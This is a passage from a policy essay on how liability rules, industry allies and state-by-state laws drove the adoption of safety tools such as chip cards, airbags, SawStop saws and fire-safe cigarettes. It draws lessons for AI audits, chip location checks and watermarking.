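|---|---|---|
| Bank issues chip cards | Bank $100, shop $300 | Bank $100, shop $1,000 |
| Bank keeps striped cards | Bank $1,000, shop $300 | Bank $1,000, shop nothing |

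The bank is better off issuing chip cards whether or not the shop buys a reader, and once the bank issues them, the shop is better off buying a reader. Under the old rule, a bank that issued cards before the shop had a reader would have paid $1,100, because it would have bought the cards and still covered the fraud losses.

### How fast shops switched and how far fraud fell

Most shops missed the date. Visa counted 392,000 American locations accepting chips in September 2015, fewer than one in ten judging by its later totals. The share of storefronts accepting them reached half (Visa, 2017), then 63% by March 2018 (Visa, 2018) and 80% by June 2019 (Visa, 2019). The Kansas City Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, found that both card and reader used the chip in under 5% of in-person card transactions in 2015 and in nearly 90% of credit card transactions by 2022.

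Some of the latecomers were willing to adopt the tool. Two Florida shops sued the card networks in 2016, saying that they had bought chip readers but could not use them without industry certification, and were paying for fraud while they waited. A liability shift is unfair and achieves nothing as long as the people it charges cannot adopt the tool.

Visa reported that between September 2015 and March 2019, the value of counterfeit fraud fell 87% at merchants that had upgraded and 62% at all merchants. The 62% figure is the better measure, because criminals who could no longer use a fake card at a shop that had upgraded could try one that had not.

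The Kansas City Fed's figures for debit cards are less encouraging. On networks that traditionally ask for a PIN, counterfeit fraud fell from 32 cents per $1,000 of in-person spending in 2015 to 17 cents in 2021. On networks such as Visa's and Mastercard's, which traditionally relied on signatures, it fell from 90 cents to 66 cents by 2017 but was back at 91 cents by 2021. Visa's figures include credit cards and stop in 2019, so both sets of figures can be right. One likely cause of the rebound is that American cards kept their magnetic stripes. Criminals made counterfeits with deliberately damaged chips, so card readers accepted the stripe instead.

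Other thieves moved online, where a chip doesn't prevent fraud. The Federal Reserve estimated in 2018 that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote purchases rose from about $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Some of that rise would have happened anyway because online shopping was growing. But the card networks had reason to expect a shift from experience abroad. Figliola cites an Atlanta Fed study of five countries that had switched to chips earlier, and remote fraud rose in all of them except France.

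### The missing PIN

A chip makes a card hard to copy, but a thief can still use a stolen card unless it requires a PIN. Retailers argued that PINs would cut fraud far more than signatures would, and in November 2015 nine attorneys general asked banks and card networks to adopt PINs as soon as possible. Most American banks issued chip cards that needed only a signature, and in 2018 the networks dropped the signature requirement.

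The retailers were largely right about the fraud. Between 2015 and 2021, losses from lost and stolen debit cards rose from 16 to 45 cents per $1,000 on the signature networks, but only from 11 to 16 cents on the PIN networks. Retailers also suspected that Visa and Mastercard resisted PINs because a purchase confirmed by PIN can travel over smaller networks that compete with them for fees, a complaint Walmart made when it sued Visa in 2016. That motive is plausible but doesn't fully explain the resistance. Banks generally bore the loss when someone used a stolen chip card at a chip reader, so they would have saved money by adding PINs if the fraud had been costly enough. They may have feared that customers who forgot a PIN would use a rival's card.

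Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) found that merchants' share of the losses had risen significantly since the shift, and expected the increase to fade as more merchants upgraded. It did fade on the PIN networks, but on the signature networks merchants were losing 79 cents per $1,000 by 2021 and banks 43 cents. The networks had written the rule themselves, and it put no new cost on a bank that left out the PIN. Anyone negotiating a liability law for AI should likewise check which losses the draft does not reassign.

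### What AI developers owe now

In the United States, people harmed by an AI model rely mostly on general state law. They can sue for negligence, which requires proving that the developer was careless, or under product liability law, which usually requires proving that the product was defective. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. A federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, but creates no new liability for harm, according to the office of its author, Senator Scott Wiener. The EU has gone further with a revised directive that treats software as a product and is due to apply to products put on sale after 9 December 2026.

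Congress has several AI liability proposals but has passed none of them. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers for defective design or failure to warn, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators wanted to include a duty of care for AI companies in a draft that would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That draft could give injured people more rights or fewer, depending on which state claims survived.

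The draft SAFE AI Act, which has two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, comes closest to shifting liability. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A lab sued for negligence can currently argue that it took reasonable care and that nobody could have foreseen what the model did, and this clause would weaken that defense. A template state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, would remove the defense altogether by barring developers from pleading that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

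It is unclear how committed the sponsors are to the liability clause. Their November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), promotes civil penalties and emergency powers but does not mention liability. Most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. Meanwhile, the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, so an order may bring in audits well before liability does.

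The strongest version of this idea is strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it was careful. Critics usually object that this would inhibit innovation. The Institute for Law & AI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for harm they cause, so a model that does more good than harm should still be worth building. That doesn't always follow, because a developer collects only part of the good. Suppose a model brings the public $10 billion of benefits and causes $1 billion of harm, but earns its developer $800 million. Under strict liability, the developer would not release it. The problem is smaller for harm that a developer can cheaply prevent, which is where a safety tool is most useful.

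### Whether insurers would reward audited models

Companies that face liability usually buy insurance, which gives insurers a reason to care about safety. Brundage and colleagues count insurers among those who need reliable ways to verify a lab's safeguards, and want clearer insurance rules to speed the adoption of audits.

Suppose a careful lab has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm and a careless one has a 3% chance. Their expected harm is $5 million and $15 million a year. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge each about $10 million. If a $2 million audit reveals the difference, the careful lab pays $7 million in all, including the audit. The insurer can then guess that the lab without an audit is the careless one and charge it $15 million. That lab would save $8 million a year by becoming careful and getting audited, which is worthwhile if the extra care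 costs less than that.

The argument depends on audits predicting losses, and nobody has yet shown that AI audits do. Car insurers, who backed airbags, had decades of crash records, while AI insurers have few claims to learn from. Some of the argument's supporters also have a stake in it. Two of the paper's many co-authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which arranges insurance for AI systems, and its lead author works at AVERI, which promotes AI audits.

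In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some business policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide such requests quickly, whether or not they approve them, and to make explicit cover for AI risks a condition of government contracts with frontier labs. An exclusion doesn't necessarily make a rich lab less careful, since the lab would bear the whole loss. But it removes an insurer that might have demanded an audit, and people harmed by a lab with little money may get nothing.

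### Harm that nobody can trace

The networks knew whom to charge because every card payment leaves a record of the card, the bank and the shop, but a fraudulent email written by AI usually doesn't show which model wrote it.

Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute would allow joint and several liability along an AI model's value chain, meaning that a victim could recover the full loss from any one of the companies responsible. This helps when a developer and the company using its model blame each other, but not when nobody knows which model caused the harm.

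A law that divided the cost of untraceable harm equally among all the labs would remove most of the reward for safety. Suppose five labs each cause $20 million of such harm and each pays a fifth of the $100 million total. If one lab spends $10 million on a tool that prevents all its own harm, the total falls to $80 million and its share falls to $16 million, so it has spent $10 million to save $4 million.

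### Harm larger than the company

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, analyses defendants who cannot pay for the harm they cause. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent any harm larger than that. It also has too little reason to buy insurance, because part of the premium would cover harm it would not otherwise have to pay for.

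For example, a lab worth $50 billion might run a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the lab's expected loss is only $50 million. An audit that halved the risk would be worth $500 million a year to the public and $25 million to the lab. If the audit cost $100 million, the lab would refuse it. Insurance would not close the gap. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, and one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower.

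Lawmakers could also make deployers liable, such as a hospital that uses an AI model. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could seek dismissal from a lawsuit if the developer was available and solvent, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The hospital would therefore have a reason to avoid a developer that might go bankrupt. This helps with ordinary injuries, but no hospital could pay for a $1 trillion disaster either.

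The Institute for Law & AI suggests that labs should also face consequences for smaller harms that show a catastrophe was reasonably likely. If the lab in the example had 100 such accidents for every catastrophe, it would have an accident every ten years on average. Charging it $10 billion for each accident would raise its expected payments to $1 billion a year, and it could afford to pay. But no court could estimate the ratio of accidents to catastrophes with much confidence. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, so an accident that did $10 million of damage would rarely support a penalty above about $100 million. There may also be no working court to hear claims after a bad enough disaster.

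### Reasons not to look

A lab that must pay for harm only if it knew of the fault can protect itself by not looking for one. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that he had been unaware of chips being diverted to China through a customer, Megaspeed. Representative Brian Mast accused him of "very willful blindness", as Hashim and colleagues report. The accusation is unproven. American courts treat avoidance as knowledge only when a person believed something was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it, not when the person merely failed to ask.

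Strict liability gives a lab less reason to avoid looking for faults, because a lab that must pay for the harm either way saves money by finding the fault first. Some reason remains, since juries can still add punitive damages when they learn that a company knew about a fault. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, or legal protection, for good-faith audits, as long as these leave no gap in liability. For example, a law might stop plaintiffs from using an audit report as proof of carelessness if the lab promptly fixed the fault, but still make the lab pay for any harm.

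The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they disclose how they trained and tested their models. According to VentureBeat, Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project advised on the draft and tentatively endorsed it, but he objected that a company could keep its secrets by accepting liability. A lab that expects few successful lawsuits would probably do that.

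### Which AI tools it suits

Liability is the best fit for interpretability audits, at least when a victim can trace the harm and the lab can afford to pay for it. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, for example, it may be possible to identify the model from records. Liability also lets a lab choose whichever kind of audit prevents the most harm for the money. That freedom matters because the evidence on interpretability audits is mixed, whereas Europe had years of experience with chip cards before American shops that refused them had to pay for the resulting fraud.

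Location checks fit this approach less well, because a smuggled chip may do harm by improving a foreign army's weapons, and that harm has no obvious plaintiff or price. A government could instead charge the seller a fixed sum for each chip that went missing. If 2% of chips went missing and the charge were $10,000 each, a check that prevented all of these losses would save the seller an average of $200 per chip sold. But a seller that never checks may never learn which chips are missing, so the law would have to make sellers prove where their chips are.

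Liability alone discourages AI labs from watermarking their output, because a watermark gives victims the evidence they need to sue the lab, while fakes from a lab that adds no mark remain hard to trace. A legal duty to mark output, like the EU's, would have to come before liability.

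## Enlisting groups that gain from the tool, as insurers did with airbags

Changing safety rules can take decades, and the public seldom stays organised that long. Another industry may stay organised if the tool would save it money. Advocates can look for such a group with the funds, technical staff and patience to match the companies that resist, and work with it.

American car insurers were one such group in the dispute over airbags. In an invented example, an insurer that pays $1 billion a year for injuries and expects airbags to cut that by 5% would save $50 million a year. A campaign that raised the chance of an airbag rule by 20 percentage points would be worth $10 million for each year the saving lasted. The insurer would gain the same amount whichever company made the airbags. Competition and state regulators would shrink this gain by pushing premiums down, so the real incentive was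 weaker than in this example.

*Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), the fullest history of the dispute, is by a partisan. Albaum discloses having been an officer of an insurer that backed airbags and a board member of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the insurers' research body. But the book also reports much that is awkward for the insurers.

### The first rules and the White House

Federal rules required seat belts in new cars from the late 1960s, but few Americans wore them. So in 1969 the government began work on "passive restraints", which protect people without their having to do anything. By spring 1971 its rule covered every car built after 15 August 1973, and in practice it required airbags.

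Ford objected most strongly. Frontline's *Nixon & Detroit* (2002) reproduces tapes and memos from the April 1971 meeting where Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca complained to President Nixon about safety rules. Ford said that new requirements could raise the price of a car by $700 or $800 within four years. Three days later, Nixon's assistant John Ehrlichman told Transportation Secretary John Volpe that the president wanted the order suspended. Volpe called this a mistake but complied. Ehrlichman later testified that Nixon also wanted an aide to ask Ford for a political contribution.

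In October 1971 the government proposed postponing the requirement to August 1975 and letting car makers use the seat-belt interlock in the meantime. It adopted the change in February 1972. According to a White House memo quoted by Albaum, the car makers privately found the new date entirely acceptable but planned to say in public that they would have preferred a later one, "for political purposes".

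The car makers also sued. In December 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the government's power to require passive restraints, but found its specification for the crash-test dummy too vague, so the 1975 deadline lapsed. Nixon's order had already delayed the requirement by two years, and this flaw delayed it by several more.

### General Motors' airbag cars

General Motors (GM) was more hopeful about airbags than Ford was. It built a test fleet of 1,000 Chevrolets in 1973, then offered airbags on some larger cars for the 1974 to 1976 model years. It had once talked about making a million cars with airbags, but sold about 10,000. GM said it had spent $60 million on the project and lost $250 on every airbag system it sold.

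GM concluded that the public didn't want airbags. In its survey of 475 buyers of large 1975 Oldsmobiles, only 3% had bought the option. About 1% said they would be very interested at $300, but about a third said so at $100. The low sales therefore reflected the price as much as buyers' views of the device, and the price depended on how many GM made. The oil crisis had also cut sales of the large cars that offered airbags. Allstate, a leading insurer, questioned whether GM had really tried to sell them.

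The GM cars supplied the first real crash data, but not enough. By April 1976 airbags had inflated in 89 crashes, which killed four people. James Gregory, the departing head of NHTSA, the federal car safety agency, still recommended a passive restraint rule, but called the limited data its "Achilles heel". Most airbag suppliers had already stopped investing because they had no firm orders.

### What the insurers brought

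In 1969 the insurers hired William Haddon, the government's first highway safety chief, to turn the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) into a serious research organisation. Their interest in airbags grew in the mid-1970s, when repair and medical costs were rising and the federal government briefly froze car insurance premiums. Haddon and Allstate's chief lawyer, Donald Schaffer, persuaded the industry that passive restraints such as airbags would control its costs.

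Allstate bought newspaper advertisements about a doctor who believed airbags had saved him and his wife. IIHS filmed crash tests and showed them at government hearings. The insurers later hired the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that scrapping the passive restraint rule would cost the country a net $4.5 billion. NHTSA disagreed with him about how many people would use automatic belts, but it could not ignore an analysis of that quality.

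State Farm weakened the insurers' case by urging the government to require passive restraints while refusing to give its own customers a discount for them until it had claims data. Officials asked why they should act on evidence too weak to justify a discount. State Farm replied that it expected savings but could not predict their size. Allstate and Nationwide had been more consistent, offering discounts of 30% on some kinds of injury cover.

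### The 1981 repeal

In 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman chose a demonstration programme over a rule. His successor, Brock Adams, reversed that decision in 1977 and required passive restraints, starting with the 1982 models and covering all new cars by September 1983. Car makers could choose between airbags and automatic belts, which close around a person on their own. NHTSA expected airbags in 60% of new cars, according to the Supreme Court opinion published by FindLaw. By 1981 car makers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners could easily detach most of those belts permanently.

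The Reagan administration first delayed the rule by a year, although NHTSA estimated that the delay would cause 75 to 490 more deaths. In October 1981 NHTSA's new head, Raymond Peck, repealed the rule. The car makers had chosen the weakest way of complying, which was to install detachable belts. Peck argued that people would detach them, so the rule would cost about $1 billion a year for little benefit. GM and Chrysler had suggested this argument.

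Allstate had led the insurers' campaign for years, but its chairman did not want to lead an attack on a new president's decision. Because the campaign had more than one backer, State Farm could take over, and it hired the law firm Arnold & Porter to challenge the repeal.

### The Supreme Court's reasoning

State Farm won in the appeals court in 1982. In June 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court also ruled against the repeal, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. The car makers had argued that judges should examine a repeal as lightly as they examine an agency's refusal to make a rule. The justices disagreed, because the safety law treated revoking a standard like establishing one. NHTSA could change its policy, but it had to give a reasoned explanation.

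All nine justices found that it had not done so for airbags. If detachable belts were useless, the obvious remedy was to stop accepting them and require airbags, which NHTSA considered effective. Peck's decision had not discussed that option. Justice Byron White wrote that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" and lost, so its preference for a poor belt could not justify repealing the rule.

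The justices split five to four on the belts. The majority said NHTSA had been too quick to treat detachable automatic belts like ordinary ones, because an automatic belt stays fastened until someone undoes it, while an ordinary belt protects only people who remember to fasten it. Justice William Rehnquist and three colleagues thought NHTSA had adequately explained its decision on the belts. They added that a new president's election is a perfectly reasonable cause for an agency to reassess costs and benefits, as long as it obeys the law.

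The Court sent the question back to the government without ordering anyone to install airbags, but its ruling made a second repeal hard to defend. James Burnley, then the Transportation Department's chief lawyer, concluded that just rewriting the reasons for the repeal would not work, though the White House's regulatory reviewer was not convinced.

### The 1984 rule and its escape clause

Elizabeth Dole, the new transportation secretary, issued a compromise in July 1984. Car makers had to put automatic protection in 10% of cars built from September 1986 and in all cars built from September 1989. During the phase-in, a car with a driver's airbag and automatic protection for the front passenger counted as one and a half cars. But the requirement would lapse if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the population had passed seat belt laws that met federal criteria.

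This escape clause led the car makers to found a group called Traffic Safety Now to campaign for state belt laws. Insurers and safety groups also supported belt laws, but tried to make each one miss at least one of the federal criteria. New Jersey, for example, set a maximum fine of $20 when the criteria required at least $25. California's law included a clause that would revoke it if the federal government ever counted it towards the two-thirds.

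Belt use among drivers in NHTSA's 19-city survey rose from 14% in 1984 to 42% in 1987, after years in which no state would pass a belt law for adults. The tactic also did some harm, because most of the new laws let police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another reason. IIHS's own research found that this made the laws less effective. Albaum holds the insurers and consumer groups partly responsible for these weak terms. They could fairly answer that Dole's rule had forced them to choose between strong belt laws and airbags.

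### From government orders to a selling point

After the repeal, Peck had tried to keep airbag development going without a rule. NHTSA and the government's purchasing agency planned to order 5,000 compact cars with driver's airbags, and Ford agreed to supply them as 1985 models. The order was tiny in a market of about 10 million cars a year, but it gave Ford a reason to adapt the airbag to a compact car. Government contracts like this one also helped a few suppliers stay in business.

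Private buyers were slower. By February 1987 Ford had sold only 749 of these compacts with the airbag option, which cost about $815. Ford temporarily cut the price to $295 that May.

Ford also needed more time to develop a passenger airbag that would not injure children. In 1986 it asked NHTSA to keep accepting cars with a driver's airbag and an ordinary passenger belt after the 1989 deadline. Ford had first taken the request to IIHS, whose board agreed to support it. NHTSA granted the extension until September 1993. The deal benefited the insurers by putting airbags instead of automatic belts in millions of cars. The consumer advocates Joan Claybrook and Clarence Ditlow opposed it because they thought Ford was exaggerating the problems with passenger airbags.

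In May 1988 Chrysler became the first American company to commit to making driver's airbags standard. Its chief executive, Lee Iacocca, had lobbied Nixon against airbags 17 years earlier. Chrysler advertised the change heavily. In March 1990 two Chrysler LeBarons with airbags collided head-on in Virginia and both drivers walked away. Chrysler used the crash in a television campaign. By then 27% of new cars had a driver's airbag.

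Congress made airbags compulsory in December 1991. According to Kratzke (1995), *Regulatory History of Automatic Crash Protection in FMVSS 208*, all new cars and light trucks had to have them by 1998. The car makers did not object to the goal, but they asked for more time and objected to a law that named a technology. The insurers took no position. For cars, the law mostly required what buyers already wanted.

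The deadline for automatic protection in all new cars had slipped 16 years, from August 1973 to September 1989. American car makers had shown little interest in selling airbags when no rule was pending, which suggests the market would not have produced them without a mandate. Airbags did spread through Europe in the 1990s without one, but Albaum attributes European demand to good experience with airbags in the United States.

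### How many lives airbags saved

NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved nearly 11,000 drivers and 2,500 front passengers by October 2003. It later estimated that they saved 50,457 people from 1987 to 2017.

Researchers estimate how many lives airbags save by comparing frontal crashes with side and rear crashes, in which a front airbag should make little difference. Suppose that cars without airbags have 1,000 deaths in frontal crashes for every 1,000 in other crashes, and similar cars with airbags have 820. Airbags have then cut frontal deaths by 18%, the figure NHTSA obtained for drivers in 1994. Analysts use this percentage to calculate the number of lives saved. If 820 people died despite an 18% reduction, about 1,000 would have died without airbags, so airbags saved about 180.

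NHTSA checked this result by comparing drivers who had an airbag with passengers in the same cars who did not. Both methods showed that airbags reduced driver deaths across all crashes, by 12% with the original method and 8% with this one. The difference is a fair indication of how uncertain the size of the reduction is.

The benefit was much smaller than the airbag's supporters had promised. In 1983 NHTSA had lowered its estimate of how much airbags with lap belts would reduce deaths from 66% to between 20% and 44%, and IIHS had protested that the bottom of that range was too low. Far more people were wearing belts by the 1990s, which left fewer for airbags to save and explains part of the gap, but the car makers who had called the forecasts too optimistic were still right.

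### The children and small adults whom airbags killed

Early airbags inflated with enough force to kill someone sitting very close. By June 1998, NHTSA had linked them to 105 deaths, often in slow crashes that people would normally survive. Sixty-one of the dead were infants or children. Most of the children were unrestrained, and most of the infants were in rear-facing seats directly in front of the airbag. Another 40 were drivers, of whom 30 were women, and 12 of those women were no taller than 5 feet 2 inches. NHTSA's investigations linked airbags to more than 290 deaths from 1990 to 2008.

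In 1996 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that passenger airbags cut deaths among front passengers of all ages by 18% in frontal crashes but raised deaths among children under ten by 33%.

The car makers had warned of this. In 1972 researchers paid by GM used baboons as stand-ins for small children and reported that an inflating airbag could seriously injure or kill a baboon that was out of the normal seating position. Car makers raised the danger repeatedly over the next 14 years, but they weakened the warning by announcing several times that they had solved the problem, and by raising it alongside objections that proved wrong or exaggerated, such as the claim that the public would never accept airbags.

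The insurers handled the risk to children badly. IIHS responded to the warning in 1975 with a survey of 4,602 children in cars, and stressed that only 123 were sitting where an airbag would hit them early. That is nearly 3%, which is a lot of children in a country with tens of millions. In 1984 the government accepted that airbags might sometimes kill a child, but thought the danger mainly affected those under three and that even badly positioned occupants were safer overall with an airbag.

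The car makers had also argued that an airbag should supplement a seat belt. American rules required airbags to protect an unbelted adult in a 30 mph crash, which takes a large and forceful bag. Many European airbags were 30% to 50% smaller because most drivers there wore belts. Studies of small samples of European crashes found none of the serious problems seen in America, but the smaller bags may have protected people less well in severe crashes.

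In 1997 NHTSA began letting car makers reduce the force of airbags by 20% to 35%. It also required stronger warning labels and told parents to put children in the back seat. NHTSA's head, Ricardo Martinez, later acknowledged he had accepted that some young adults might die so that more children would live. In 2000 the agency adopted a rule requiring airbags that adjust their force or switch off when a small person is in the seat.

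The insurers' campaign was worthwhile because airbags have saved far more people than they have killed. But an ally that profits from a tool has a reason to play down its dangers, so someone else should test its safety. If the government had taken the baboon results more seriously in 1984, it could have required tests with child-sized dummies before passenger airbags went on sale.

### The table saw that stops on touching skin

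The inventor of a safer table saw had no such ally. SawStop's saw passes a weak electrical signal through its blade. When skin touches the blade, the signal changes and a spring drives an aluminium block into the teeth, stopping the blade within a few thousandths of a second. The user usually gets a small cut instead of losing a finger.

Steve Gass, a physicist and patent lawyer, developed the device in the late 1990s and hoped to license it. Martin recounts in *Government REVERSES SawStop Decision*, a post on a woodworkers' forum, that the established saw makers declined to license it for years, so Gass's company, SawStop, began making saws itself. A forum post is weak evidence, but the outline is well known. SawStop also petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require such protection on all table saws.

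The National Consumers League, which supported the rule, says that table saw blades injure 54,850 Americans a year and cause 4,000 amputations, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*. The League puts the yearly cost at more than $4 billion, or about $73,000 per injury, which presumably covers much more than medical bills. In 2017 the CPSC estimated that a rule would bring net benefits of $625 million to $2.3 billion a year. The main cost was higher prices for buyers, since SawStop's saws sold for several hundred dollars more than ordinary ones.

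The strongest objection concerned patents. The proposed rule did not name SawStop, but rivals said they could not comply without infringing its patents. SawStop had supported their case by winning an order that kept a competing Bosch saw out of the United States. In February 2024 the company promised to give up one key patent (Occupational Health & Safety, *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule for Table Saws*, 2024). The promise would take effect only when a rule did, which SawStop thought was probably many years away, according to its statement in Industry Today.

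Less than three months later, SawStop sued Felder, a saw maker whose different safety technology CPSC staff had identified as a potential competitor. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) cited the lawsuit as evidence that SawStop meant to be a "gatekeeper". SawStop could reply that its rivals had refused its offer of a licence, and that inventors rely on patents to recover their costs. Both points are reasonable, but they did not reassure commissioners who feared that a rule would create a monopoly.

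The CPSC had begun work on the rule in October 2011. Feldman later became its chairman and announced in August 2025 that the agency would drop the rule along with several others. Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”* quotes his complaint about rules that impose unnecessary costs or reduce competition. The Federal Trade Commission also opposed the saw rule because of its effect on competition. On 29 September 2025 the CPSC withdrew the proposal and said it did not intend to issue a final rule (CPSC, 2025). Any new attempt would have to start with a new proposal.

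By then the patent objection was getting weaker. Some of SawStop's patents had expired, and Altendorf and Felder were selling saws with other protective systems, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*.

SawStop was a weak ally because it was one small firm facing a whole industry, and its motives were suspect because its profit depended on who supplied the device. Feldman also questioned staff at a 2023 meeting about their use of data that SawStop had provided, according to the minutes (CPSC, 2023). Car insurers, by contrast, had no airbag patents to protect, so nobody could accuse them of seeking a monopoly.

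The groups that paid for saw injuries might have made better allies, but none campaigned on the scale of the car insurers, probably because the injuries cost each of them too little. Even the full $4 billion is less than 0.1% of what Americans spend on health care.

Allies who profit from a safety tool can still be right about the danger, and table saws do cut off fingers. Supporters of a patented tool can remove much of the suspicion about their motives by settling the licence terms before they ask for a rule. One model is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which lets a court order the owner of an essential pollution-control patent to license it on reasonable terms. SawStop's promise might have eased suspicion in the same way if it had come in 2011 and covered every patent a competitor needed.

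### Who could play the insurers' part for AI

The comparison with airbags suggests looking for allies other than the companies that insure AI labs. Car insurers mostly covered drivers and their passengers, not car makers, and they could not simply exclude crashes from a car policy. Insurers can exclude AI from a business policy, and some have already asked to, which would leave them with nothing to gain from reducing the risks they exclude.

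Insurers that cover companies against hacking and banks that refund fraud victims are closer equivalents. Both lose money when criminals use AI, whichever lab made the model. They could support audits that test whether a model helps attackers, or watermarks that expose a cloned voice. But they can also raise prices, or refuse claims from customers who took too few precautions. An insurer could show commitment by charging lower premiums to businesses that use audited models, since it would be risking its own money on the tool.

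Audit firms have the expertise and would gain directly from compulsory audits. Most have far less money than the labs, and many would depend on them for fees. They would also profit from audits that find nothing, so they have more reason to ask for frequent audits than rigorous ones. If a law required a technique that only one firm could perform, that firm would be in SawStop's position. Lawmakers could avoid this by accepting any method that finds faults researchers have planted in a test model.

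Large customers such as hospitals, banks and government departments can act without waiting for a law. A health service could buy only models that have passed an interpretability audit, much as the American government ordered cars with airbags before ordinary buyers wanted them. Even a modest order could keep a few specialist auditors in business. But a customer cares most about faults that would hurt it. A hospital has good reason to pay to check whether a model misjudges certain patients, but little reason to pay to check whether it would help someone attack a power grid. The hospital may also prefer to keep the results private.

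Security vendors know the technology well and want to sell it. For example, shipment-tracking companies already back location checks on chips. Such firms can show lawmakers that a tool works, but each will favour a rule that suits its own product. Some may oppose a rival tool. Pangram, for instance, sells a detector that recognises AI text without a watermark, so a free public service that read every lab's watermark could take some of its customers.

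Text watermarks have the weakest potential allies. Schools, publishers and newspapers would each benefit a little, but none has lost money on the scale that brought car insurers into politics. The labs may have a stronger interest, because they need to keep AI-written text from making up too much of their training data. Each lab therefore has a selfish reason to support a shared detector, which would help it filter out text marked by its rivals.

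## Starting with one state, from fire-safe cigarettes to AI laws

An industry that can stop a safety rule in a national legislature may not be able to stop it in every state. Supporters can pass the rule in one state where the industry is weak, use the results to answer its objections, and ask other states to copy the rule. Eventually, selling two versions of the product costs companies more than making every unit safer. American cigarettes changed this way between 2004 and 2011, after decades in which Congress had ordered only research.

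Suppose a safer design would add $50 million a year to a company's costs if the company used it everywhere, and keeping the old and new versions separate would cost $20 million a year. If states with 10% of its sales require the safer design, the company can comply there for $25 million, with $5 million going to the design and $20 million to keeping the versions separate, so it sells both. Once the rule covers more than 60% of its sales, selling both costs more than $50 million, so switching completely is cheaper. If keeping the versions separate cost only $1 million, the company would keep selling the old one until the rule covered 98% of its sales.

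### The tobacco companies' research body

Cigarette makers had resisted evidence about their product for half a century before any state made them change its design. In late 1953 the cancer researchers Ernst Wynder, Evarts Graham and Adele Croninger reported that painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice caused tumours. That December the heads of most of the big American tobacco companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, saying they believed their products were not injurious and promising to pay for research.

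They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, to hand out the money. It paid respected scientists who did some good work, but much of their research concerned basic biology or other possible causes of cancer. For decades the companies could say that the question was still open and that they were helping to answer it. An executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris USA* that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

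Doubt about the dangers of smoking suited the companies because it gave smokers who wanted to carry on enough reason to put off quitting, and juries enough reason not to blame the company. But a company that had told courts for years that nobody had proved its cigarettes dangerous could not easily advertise a safer one.

### The cigarette that Liggett shelved

Liggett & Myers, which had stayed out of the 1954 statement, faced this problem in the 1970s. Its chemists found that adding palladium and a nitrate salt to tobacco changed how it burned. Tar from the treated cigarettes caused far fewer tumours in mice. The company called the work Project XA and came close to selling the cigarette, but never did.

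In 1988, James Mold, who had helped run the research, explained why when he testified in a lawsuit over the death of a smoker named Rose Cipollone. He said Liggett feared that selling the new cigarette would amount to admitting that its other brands caused cancer. He also said that lawyers attended the project's meetings and collected the notes afterwards. He had heard secondhand that Philip Morris had threatened to retaliate if Liggett went ahead.

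Liggett answered that results in mice did not prove the cigarette safer for people. This was reasonable, since many smokers had switched to low-tar brands that turned out to be no safer, partly because people drew on them harder. But scientific doubt does not explain why lawyers collected the notes, and Liggett could have published its results and let others test them.

A rule requiring a safer design in every cigarette would have removed much of Liggett's fear, because a company that changes its product to obey the law admits little about its earlier products. Such a rule would also have made a competitor's threat pointless. No such rule existed for tar, and nobody knew enough to write one. Fire was a simpler danger, and by the late 1980s the government had good reason to think that the companies could reduce the risk.

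### A cigarette that goes out

A cigarette dropped on a sofa or bed can smoulder for hours before the fabric catches fire. *Association between fire-safe cigarette legislation and residential fire deaths* (Yau and Marshall, 2014) describes a simple remedy in which the manufacturer puts two or three thin bands of less porous paper around the tobacco. When the burning tip reaches a band, less air gets through, and the cigarette usually goes out unless someone is drawing on it.

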